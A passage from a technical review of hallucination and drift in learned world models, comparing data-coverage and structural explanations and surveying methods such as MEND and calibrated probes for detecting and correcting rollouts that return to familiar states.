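| Signal before division | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scene motion $m$ | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Signal after division | 2.0 | 0.2 |
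| PSNR of the model's prediction | 30 dB | 30 dB |
| PSNR of repeating the last frame | 35 dB | 20 dB |
| Rollout score | −5 dB | +10 dB |

The model is equally accurate in both scenes, but the quiet scene has a lower score because repeating a frame is hard to beat when little moves. Dividing by a small amount of motion also makes its signal higher.

Another of their tests suggests that this matters. They measured how well different quantities identify two types of failure, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

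| Quantity | Actions hardly matter | Rollout no better than a repeated frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance across seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone identified bad rollouts almost as well as the three signals. The signals had a clearer advantage in finding cases where the actions hardly mattered. Calculating the correlation separately for scenes with similar amounts of motion would show how much the signals add beyond motion.

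### Filling gaps in the data

Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds of hallucination occur because the training data contain too few examples of some situations and actions. They tested two remedies.

The one that needs fewer resources changes how often training uses each recording. Ordinary sampling favours tasks with long episodes, so the 20 largest tasks supply 26 per cent of the frames and the 20 smallest supply 0.7 per cent. Hansen and Wang continued training with balanced sampling, which gives every task the same weight. When they used it for both parts of the model, reconstruction improved by 0.44 dB and the rollout score by 0.88 dB. Shuffling the actions also had a larger effect, which means the predictions depended more on them.

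Some of these gains could have come from additional training rather than balanced sampling, but other versions of the experiment help separate the two effects. When only the tokenizer had balanced sampling and the transformer had the same amount of ordinary training, the rollout score rose by 0.42 dB. Balanced sampling for the transformer therefore accounts for the remaining 0.46 dB. Balanced sampling did not improve reconstruction on the ten new tasks (PSNR was 17.1 dB with it and 17.3 dB without), as expected, since changing the sampling cannot add images that the dataset doesn't contain.

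The other remedy was to collect 50 recordings for each new task and continue training on them. In one collection method, which Hansen and Wang call curiosity, the agent simulates several plans inside the world model, carries out the one with the highest round-trip residual and adds the result to the training data. The task score in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how well an agent performs when it plans with the resulting model. Random actions score 0.118.

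| New recordings | Reconstruction PSNR | Rollout score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 dB | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| No movement | 34.7 dB | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 dB | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36.1 dB | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert | 35.9 dB | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 dB | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | 37.9 dB | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Even recordings without movement doubled the reconstruction PSNR, because they added images of the new environments to the tokenizer's training data. Retraining the tokenizer was essential, since with random-action recordings but a frozen tokenizer, the rollout score rose only to −11.3 dB.

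More accurate videos did not always make the model more useful for planning. Recordings of random actions raised the rollout score by about 15 dB, but the task score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. This drop could be chance, since each task score comes from only three episodes per task, or it could be because random recordings rarely include the situations that matter for completing a task. Recordings collected through curiosity scored within about 10 per cent of the expert and human recordings and did not need a skilled player.

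### Comparing sequences or following one rollout

In studies that measured different things, Hansen and Wang found that warning signals track error, while Berger and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement does not.

| | Berger and colleagues | Hansen and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 model steps | 24 frames |
| Test data | Starts with very low or very high disagreement | New recordings of training tasks |
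| World model | RSSM with 230 latent numbers | Transformer with 4,096 latent numbers per frame |
| Warning signal | Disagreement of five added predictors | Three signals from the model itself |
| Actions | Chosen by the policy during the rollout | Fixed in advance |
| Comparison | Changes over time within rollouts | Differences between sequences |

The last row is probably the most important. A signal can rank sequences perfectly and still fall as the error grows within each one, as in these made-up numbers:

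| Sequence | Signal, first to last frame | Error, first to last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Medium | 2.0 to 1.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Hard | 4.0 to 3.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 |

The sequence with the highest average signal also has the highest average error, so the rank correlation between the two averages is 1. But within every sequence, the error grows fivefold while the signal falls by 20 per cent. Such a signal could help an engineer decide which tasks need more data, but an agent could not use it to decide when to end a rollout. Hansen and Wang could check for this pattern by reporting the signal and error for each frame.

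The length of the test may matter too. An RSSM can lose information about how a rollout began, but Hansen and Wang trained their transformer with a context of 24 frames, so it can attend to the real starting frames during much or all of a 24-frame test. If drift begins after those frames have left the context, the test would be too short to detect it. This is an inference, since Hansen and Wang did not compare rollouts of different lengths to check this.

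The round-trip residual has a more specific weakness. It is the length of the vector at $\hat z$ in the latent vector field that Fumero and colleagues studied, and this length is zero at an attractor. The residual should therefore be small once a latent state has been drawn to an attractor, even if the real environment is in a different state. This is also an inference, and it assumes that the transition model moves rollouts toward states that the tokenizer reproduces well. Familiar states should meet that condition because the tokenizer was trained on them.

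After division by scene motion, the residual averaged 3.86 on the new tasks and 1.33 on familiar ones, so the predicted latent states had not all settled into codes that the tokenizer reproduces well. But disagreement in *Biased Dreams* was also high at unfamiliar starts and fell later, and an average can't rule out the same pattern here. If the residual does fall during a rollout, curiosity would also give too little weight to plans that drift back to familiar states, and the agent might not collect the data needed to correct them.

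### Missing data or a structural limit

Hansen and Wang describe hallucination as mainly a problem of data coverage. Berger and colleagues describe a structural limit in the RSSM and expect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't remove it. These claims are partly compatible, because gaps in the data could determine where a model goes wrong, while its design determines what the wrong prediction looks like and whether a warning signal reveals it.

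Good evidence supports the coverage account as a guide to reducing errors. Balanced sampling helped on familiar tasks, and new recordings helped on unfamiliar ones. Tokenizers trained on much broader data also had almost no gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The best of them, from the video model Wan 2.1, had a PSNR of 36.5 dB on the familiar tasks and 36.6 dB on the unfamiliar ones.

Kang and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety. They made videos with four objects chosen from eight types, which allows 70 combinations. When the model generated videos of combinations absent from training, people judged the motion physically implausible in 67 per cent of them after training on 6 combinations, 18 per cent after 30 and 10 per cent after 60. The number of training videos also grew with the number of combinations, but in the experiments with single balls, more videos from the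 same range barely helped, so variety is the more likely cause.

This evidence does not show that coverage explains everything. Adding the right data would also correct a model whose design makes it drift, because the drift does no harm where the model has learned the correct movement. Hansen and Wang compared different data for one architecture, so they could not tell how much the architecture contributes. Two more direct measures of coverage, the distance to nearest neighbours and the number of frames, were also worse than scene motion at identifying bad rollouts, though the distance was about as good at finding cases where the actions hardly mattered. The number of frames barely predicted failure, but it is a crude measure, because a thousand similar frames may cover less than a hundred varied ones.

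Coverage also doesn't easily explain why error grew while disagreement stayed low in the *Biased Dreams* rollouts from familiar starts. Ordinary differences in timing could cause some of that error, and more data would reduce them only gradually. But Hansen and Wang's model is far larger than the RSSMs in *Biased Dreams* and learned from 200 tasks, so a limit that affects a small model of one task may matter less for it. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings apply to models with billions of parameters or to real robots.

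A fair test would train an RSSM and a transformer on the same recordings, leaving out one type of situation, and then run long rollouts of both models from that situation. If both drifted toward familiar states and their warning signals fell in the same way, the missing data would be the simpler explanation. If only the RSSM drifted, its design would have to be part of the cause. Adding the missing recordings back in small amounts would then show how much of that data each model needs to stop drifting.

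### Models without a decoder

Berger and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from features the RSSM shares with variational autoencoders. Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, are a useful comparison because they learn without reconstructing pictures. A JEPA encodes the current observation and predicts the code of a future one. This prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every picture the same code, so the training method has to prevent that.

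*LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced LeWM, a JEPA with 15 million parameters. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) explains that LeWM's training pushes its codes toward a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. This keeps the training pictures from all getting the same code, but it does not directly control where predictions go from an unfamiliar code. *LeWorldModel* also tests whether physically strange events raise the model's surprise, which is normally measured as the difference between the predicted code and the code of the next real observation. Surprise measured this way can't reveal drift in a rollout without new observations.

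*UniJEPA* (2026) reports that when planning fails, predicted trajectories typically diverge, and that this happens when part of the scene is hidden or an object is in an unfamiliar position. This seems more like the unstable rollouts of joint-angle models than the attractor effect. However, the observation is only qualitative, and a trajectory can diverge from the correct path while moving toward a familiar state.

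Many JEPAs make a single prediction for each future code, so they have no variance to serve as a warning. *EpicWorldModel* instead trains a JEPA that generates several possible futures, and uses the variance among them to guide exploration. If all those futures drifted toward the same familiar states, their variance would fall. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves a connection between a JEPA's prediction error during training and the quality of the plans made with it. Bounds of this type usually assume that new situations come from the same distribution as the training data, and an unfamiliar start violates that assumption.

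No test of the attractor effect in a JEPA has turned up. The closest evidence comes from Yalovetzky and colleagues, who measured contraction in two decoder-free predictors during rollouts from ordinary pictures. Repeating their experiment from unfamiliar starts would test the explanation that Berger and colleagues favour. If the same drift appeared without a decoder or a KL term, neither could be necessary for it.

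## Ways to detect and reduce the drift

When a rollout drifts into familiar states, a detector that examines only the current state misses the drift because that state looks ordinary. Detection therefore depends mainly on what else the detector can compare the state with. The table lists the options, starting with the one that uses the least information.

| Information the detector uses | Typical score | How drift can escape |
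|---|---|---|
| Predicted latent state | How badly an autoencoder reconstructs it | The predicted state is a familiar one |
| Predicted transition | Ensemble disagreement | The predictors agree again once the rollout reaches familiar states |
| Predicted transition and a separate model of real transitions | Distance from the states the system could have reached | Each step is possible by itself |
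| New observation | Gap between predicted and observed latent states | The encoder gives an unfamiliar picture a familiar code |

### Checking the predicted latent state

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added a detector to DINO-WM, the world model that predicts in the feature space of a pretrained image network. They trained a variational autoencoder on the latent states of the world model's own training pictures, so it should reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly. A planner then tries many action sequences inside the world model and gives each one the cost

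$$L = L_g + w \sum_i L_r(z_i).$$

Here $L_g$ is the distance between the last predicted state and the goal, $L_r(z_i)$ is the reconstruction error of each predicted state $z_i$, and $w$ is the weight on that error.

In the tests, a simulated robot arm pushed a pile of granules, pushed a rope, or picked up and placed a cloth. Jing and Boularias used the Chamfer distance to measure how far the final arrangement was from the goal. The table shows how much each weight changed that distance compared with ordinary DINO-WM, which has a weight of zero. Negative values are improvements.

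| Weight $w$ | Granules | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

Jing and Boularias's main comparison uses the best weight for each task, which overstates the method's advantage, but a weight of 0.25 beat ordinary DINO-WM on all three tasks. Chance probably accounts for some of the differences, because each percentage compares averages over only five scenes and the cloth results rise and fall irregularly as the weight grows.

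Jing and Boularias did not test the detector on long rollouts that had returned to familiar states. The penalty might favour such rollouts. Suppose one plan passes through five rare states that the model predicts correctly, each with a reconstruction error of 0.4. Another plan makes the robot drop the cloth, but the model wrongly predicts an ordinary scene one step later, so the errors are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The errors add up to a penalty of 2.0 for the first plan and only 1.0 for the plan that drops the cloth. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method is biased against unseen states, and the attractor effect would add a bias toward plans that only seem to avoid them.

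### Checking each transition

Ensemble disagreement can detect when a rollout leaves familiar states, as it does in UNISafe. But the imagination filter by Liu and colleagues can still accept such a rollout if it soon returns to familiar states. The filter flags a step if disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the running mean for that step, and discards a rollout if at least 25 per cent of its steps are flagged. A 15-step rollout from an unfamiliar start would therefore pass if its disagreement fell to a normal level after three steps.

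The filter helped their agents. With the filter and the exploration bonus, the average score on six DeepMind Control Suite tasks was 608, compared with 457 for DreamerV3. On the two tasks that also appear in *Biased Dreams*, the score rose from 270 to 315 (Hopper Hop) and from 604 to 736 (Walker Run). In the driving task, the filter improved on DreamerV3 even without the exploration bonus. But all these tests measured reward. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the discarded rollouts were less accurate than the others, or test the filter on long rollouts that had returned to familiar states.

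They also found that average disagreement rose with rollout depth on all four of their benchmarks, whereas in *Biased Dreams* it stayed flat or fell. The two studies trained their ensembles on different targets and chose different starting states, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Disagreement could also fall in a minority of rollouts even when the average rises.

Another option is to let each member of an ensemble generate its own rollout. *SJEPA* (2026) describes a version of this, in which the program draws one complete transition model at random and keeps it for the whole rollout. The spread between rollouts then includes differences that built up in earlier steps. In the one-dimensional example of the attractor effect, two models with slopes of 0.79 and 0.81 start from 5, where the real state remains:

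| Step | Difference between the two rollouts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 4.46 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 4.94 |

The difference between two models' rollouts grows for a few steps but then shrinks, because both models drift to the same place. Rolling out each model separately gives a longer warning than measuring their disagreement about single steps, but it doesn't solve the problem if all the models have the same attractor.

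Methods that accumulate uncertainty preserve the early warning that would otherwise fade. Wen and colleagues compared theirs with seventeen other measures on four world models. They report that it detected drifting rollouts on which the other measures barely changed or changed in the wrong direction.

### Calibrated confidence for video models

A detector can also learn from the world model's mistakes. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, called a probe, alongside a video model that predicts what a robot's camera will show. The probe receives the video model's internal features and the robot's action. For each small part of the predicted latent frame, it estimates the probability $q$ that the part is within a set distance of the matching part of the real, encoded frame.

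One version of the training loss is the Brier score, $(q - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if that part was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. This is a proper scoring rule, which means the true probability gives the lowest average loss. If a prediction is accurate 70 per cent of the time, an estimate of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for an estimate of 1 and 0.25 for an estimate of 0.5.

The researchers measured calibration, or how closely the estimated probabilities match the actual share of accurate predictions. On DROID, a varied collection of robot recordings, the average gap was about 7 percentage points. They then recorded 50 trajectories with a real robot arm under unfamiliar conditions, ten each with changes to the background, lighting, clutter, target objects and gripper's appearance. The average gap on these was about 10 percentage points.

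A well-calibrated probe can still fail to pick out the wrong predictions. If 90 per cent of predictions are accurate, a probe that always outputs 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but useless as a warning. The correlation between confidence and error is more informative, but it was modest: −0.37 for a version with a fixed error limit, −0.17 for a version with an adjustable limit, and −0.15 on DROID. As a rough substitute for an ensemble, Mei and colleagues also measured the variance among several videos from the same model. This variance had a correlation of 0.42 with error, slightly stronger than the probe's best result, but measuring it required generating each video several times.

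One of their examples resembles a return to familiar states. Under extreme lighting, the video model changed the scene's colours to look more like its training data, and the probe marked the recoloured areas as uncertain. This result is encouraging, but it concerns the scene's appearance rather than its movement, and the researchers did not test the probe on long rollouts that had returned to familiar states. They warn that the probe may fail to track uncertain areas over time if the video model receives only a short history, and that the theoretical guarantee of calibration applies only to data like those in training.

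### A separate model of real transitions

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, trained a detector to check whether the system could have reached the predicted state from the previous one. They trained it only on transitions that really happened, not on the world model's predictions, so it does not learn the errors in those predictions directly.

The experiments used DINO-WM without changing its weights. Its latent state is a grid of 196 tokens, one for each patch of the image. The two test environments, Wall and PointMaze, were navigation tasks in which the same state and action always lead to the same next state.

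The detector is a score network. In statistics, the score is the gradient of the log-probability density, so it points in the direction in which a state would become more probable. Alrasheed and colleagues trained the network by denoising score matching. They took a real transition from $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$, added random noise to the second state, and trained the network $s$ to point back toward the original. With $\sigma$ as the noise level and $\varepsilon$ as standard normal noise, the loss is the average of

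$$\sigma^2 \left\| s(z_{t+1} + \sigma\varepsilon \mid z_t, \sigma) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} \right\|^2.$$

For example, suppose the true next state is 2, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1. The noisy state is then 2.5 and the ideal output is −2. The network doesn't receive $\varepsilon$, so it learns the best average direction for each noisy state, given the previous state.

The same network has three uses:

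- **Detection.** A long score vector means that the predicted state is far from any likely next state.
- **Localisation.** The length of the vector for each token shows which patches of the picture are probably wrong.
- **Correction.** Tweedie's formula gives the best estimate of the noise-free state as $\hat z + \sigma^2 s$. In the example, this is $2.5 + 0.25 \times (-2) = 2$.

To correct a prediction, the algorithm takes up to ten small steps of this kind, while another term keeps the result close to the original. The noise level has to be low (0.05 in the experiments) because levels above 0.08 made the predictions worse.

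### How well MEND worked

To test detection, Alrasheed and colleagues called a prediction correct if its error was below the median and hallucinated if it was above, and used AUROC to measure how well the score separated the two groups. For localisation they used AUPRC, which summarises how reliably the highest-scoring tokens have large errors. Chance level is 0.5 for both metrics.

| | Wall | PointMaze |
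|---|---|---|
| Detection, AUROC | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Detection with a single normal distribution, AUROC | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Localisation, AUPRC | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Reduction in error after correction | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| Share of predictions improved | 98.5% | 99.5% |

MEND located errors better in PointMaze even though it detected wrong predictions less reliably there. The agent fills only a small part of the picture, so an error barely changes the total score but stands out in a few tokens.

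A single correction at the start of a rollout soon lost its effect. In Wall, applying the correction at every step reduced the error by 8.2 per cent at step 1, 5.6 per cent at step 5 and 3.5 per cent at step 9. The researchers did not test whether these gains help an agent to plan.

In longer PointMaze rollouts without new observations, the total error more than doubled as the rollout continued, but localisation hardly got worse. In the example shown, the imagined agent has wandered by step 17 into a part of the maze that the real agent never visits. That rollout did not clearly move toward common training states, so MEND remains untested on long rollouts that have returned to familiar states.

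### Errors that look like another valid future

Alrasheed and colleagues explain the small corrections by dividing each error into a normal part, which moves the prediction off the set of valid next states, and a tangent part, which moves it along that set. MEND can correct only the normal part, because a state displaced along the set is still a valid next state, and nothing in it shows that it's the wrong one.

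The one-dimensional example needs a second number to show the difference. Suppose this number is zero in every valid state. The real next state is (5, 0) and the model predicts (4, 0.5), an error of about 1.12. Correcting the normal part perfectly gives (4, 0), which reduces the error by 11 per cent, to 1. The remaining error is the drift from 5 to 4.

That drift can continue without producing an impossible transition. Suppose the real state stays at 5 only because the action is zero, and other actions could move it by up to 1 in either direction. The predicted step from 5 to 4 is then possible, and so are the next step, from 4 to 3.2, and all later ones, which are smaller still. After ten steps the rollout is at 0.54, and a detector that checks only whether each step is possible would not have flagged any of them.

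A smooth false recovery in Cheetah Run could be an error of this kind. A fallen cheetah may be able to get up with the right motor commands, so each small movement toward standing is possible even if the actual commands would leave it on the ground. MEND's score network does not receive the action, so it can't detect this mismatch. Alrasheed and colleagues tried two ways to include the action. Giving it to the score network left the AUROC on Wall at 0.80. They also used another network to estimate the action from the predicted transition and compared the estimate with the real action, but the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. The world model had used the real action to make its prediction, so even its wrong predictions were generally consistent with that action.

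MEND may do better on sudden recoveries. If a real cheetah needs at least 40 steps to get up and the imagined one needs 5, some of the predicted movements should be impossibly large. In *Biased Dreams*, disagreement from unfamiliar starts fell quickly, so at least some of the drift might be fast enough to detect. Detecting it would require enough real examples of fallen cheetahs, because the score network can't learn which movements are possible from positions that are rare in its training data. Without them, the correction could even strengthen the drift, because it uses the same formula as a denoising autoencoder, which moves states toward denser parts of the data.

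A physical law can reveal some errors that look like valid futures. A frictionless pendulum, for example, keeps the same total energy, so a prediction that it will settle into a slower swing is wrong, even though that swing would be valid for a pendulum that started with less energy. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) recovers a conserved quantity like this from a world model's latent states and restores its value during a 50-step rollout. The correction reduced prediction error for systems that conserve energy, but increased it by 0.5 per cent for damped systems, which lose energy. The benefit may be somewhat overstated because the study fitted the quantity and tested the correction on the same trajectories. A simulated running cheetah would be harder to correct because its motors add energy and its contacts with the ground remove it.

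### Comparing predictions with new observations

Real images are the most direct protection against drift. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) compares the latent state that the model predicts from its history with the one it infers after receiving a new image. It measures the difference with the KL divergence used in the RSSM's training objective. The method decides how large a difference counts as novel by making further comparisons without the history.

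If the model predicts a running cheetah and the picture shows a fallen one, the difference between the predicted state and the encoded picture should be large, even if the predicted state is familiar. The comparison fails only if the encoder maps the fallen cheetah to a familiar state. It does not need a long rollout, and I found no tests of it on long rollouts that had returned to familiar states.

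The robot gets the picture only after it has acted. It can then use the picture to discard its current plan and make a new one, which limits how far it follows a false prediction. But the check can't filter the thousands of imagined rollouts on which Dreamer trains its policy, because the robot never carries out most of the actions in them.

### Changes to the world model

Berger and colleagues suggest three kinds of change to the latent dynamics: restructuring the latent space, improving the inference of latent states, and representing those states in another form. They tested only the third, and only with a categorical RSSM, which drifted like the Gaussian one. This rules out normally distributed codes as a necessary cause but provides little evidence about other representations.

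Two cited methods restructure the latent space. The first combines reconstruction with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones. This might help the encoder give unfamiliar pictures distinct codes, but it would not necessarily stop the transition model from moving those codes together later. The second, Fourier latent dynamics, describes motion through periodic components. That suits a running gait, but a model built for regular cycles could plausibly be even more likely to predict a stride in place of a fall. No test of either method against the attractor effect has been found.

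Better inference might also reduce the drift. Becker and Neumann's VRKN uses later images to correct earlier estimates, but they measured its reward and not the direction of its rollouts.

Some other changes have reduced related errors. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* trains the decoder on latent states from free-running rollouts and measures how far each predicted latent state is from the one inferred from real observations. With this training, the latent states drifted somewhat less in the middle of the rollout. The volume-preserving predictor that Yalovetzky and colleagues tested kept separate rollouts from merging. Both results come from ordinary test trajectories, so neither shows what happens after an unfamiliar start. Hansen and Wang provide stronger evidence that collecting the missing data reduces errors in general, but doing so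 requires knowing which situations are missing.

### A test for users of a learned simulator

Users can test a learned simulator for drift before relying on it, as long as a trusted conventional simulator covers at least some of the same tasks. The procedure below extends the one in *Biased Dreams* and uses Cheetah Run as the example.

1. **Train a decoder to physical variables.** Freeze the world model, then train a separate network to turn its latent states into joint angles and torso height. Test this decoder on unusual body positions that it did not train on. If it is already wrong by 0.1 radians there, smaller errors in a rollout mean nothing.

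2. **Choose the starts in the trusted simulator.** Place the body in familiar positions, in unusual positions from which it recovers, and in positions from which it does not. Choosing them by ensemble disagreement would leave out any unfamiliar state that the encoder makes look familiar. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends a similar comparison between uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states and uncertainty just before a safety violation.

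3. **Run both simulators with the same actions.** Let the policy control the body in the trusted simulator, record its actions, and give them to the world model. Supply a few real pictures at the start so that the memory has something to work with, then none. Afterwards, reverse the roles, as Berger and colleagues did, to cover the conditions in which Dreamer trains its policy.

4. **Repeat each rollout.** An RSSM draws part of each state at random, so one rollout per start is not enough. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ran 500 from the same latent state and averaged the predictions. The individual rollouts are worth keeping too. If half the imagined cheetahs get up and half stay down, the average is a half-raised cheetah that no rollout predicted.

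5. **Measure error and uncertainty at every step.** Include the distance from each predicted latent state to its nearest training states, since falling disagreement alone doesn't prove that a rollout has returned to familiar ones. *SkyJEPA* (2026) adds a useful measure, the compounding ratio, which divides the error of a free-running rollout by the error when the model receives the real state at every step. In the one-dimensional example, the ratio at step 10 is 4.46, because the errors are 4.46 and 1.

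The table shows invented results for 200 fallen starts, with one rollout from each for simplicity. The user accepts a prediction if its disagreement is below 2 and counts it as accurate if its average joint-angle error is below 0.2 radians.

| Step | Median error (radians) | Median disagreement | Upright in world model | Upright in trusted simulator | Accepted | Accepted and accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
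| 1 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.9 | 10% | 3% | 110 | 88 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 75% | 8% | 180 | 54 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 90% | 15% | 190 | 38 |

The share of accepted predictions that are accurate falls from 80 per cent at step 5 to 30 per cent at step 15, even though the filter accepts more predictions by then. The upright columns show that the world model predicts far more recoveries than the trusted simulator produces. If the distance to the nearest training states also falls, the results fit the attractor effect. If that distance stays large while the error grows, the rollouts are going wrong in some other way. If the world model and the trusted simulator show the same number of recoveries at the same time, the predicted recoveries are probably real.

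A user who needs 95 per cent of accepted predictions to be accurate could rely on this filter only at step 1. All 20 predictions accepted at that step were correct, but with so few, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. A filter based on the highest disagreement so far would never accept more than those 20 rollouts, which is safer but leaves little to train on.

The user should report the results for familiar starts in a separate table, because an average over all starts would mostly reflect ordinary running and could hide the failures, which are rare in normal use. *Dreamer-SAC* found a similar problem in its driving model, where predicted and real rewards differed in the rare situations with negative rewards. The user should also repeat the test after retraining the world model or the policy, because either can change where the rollouts go.
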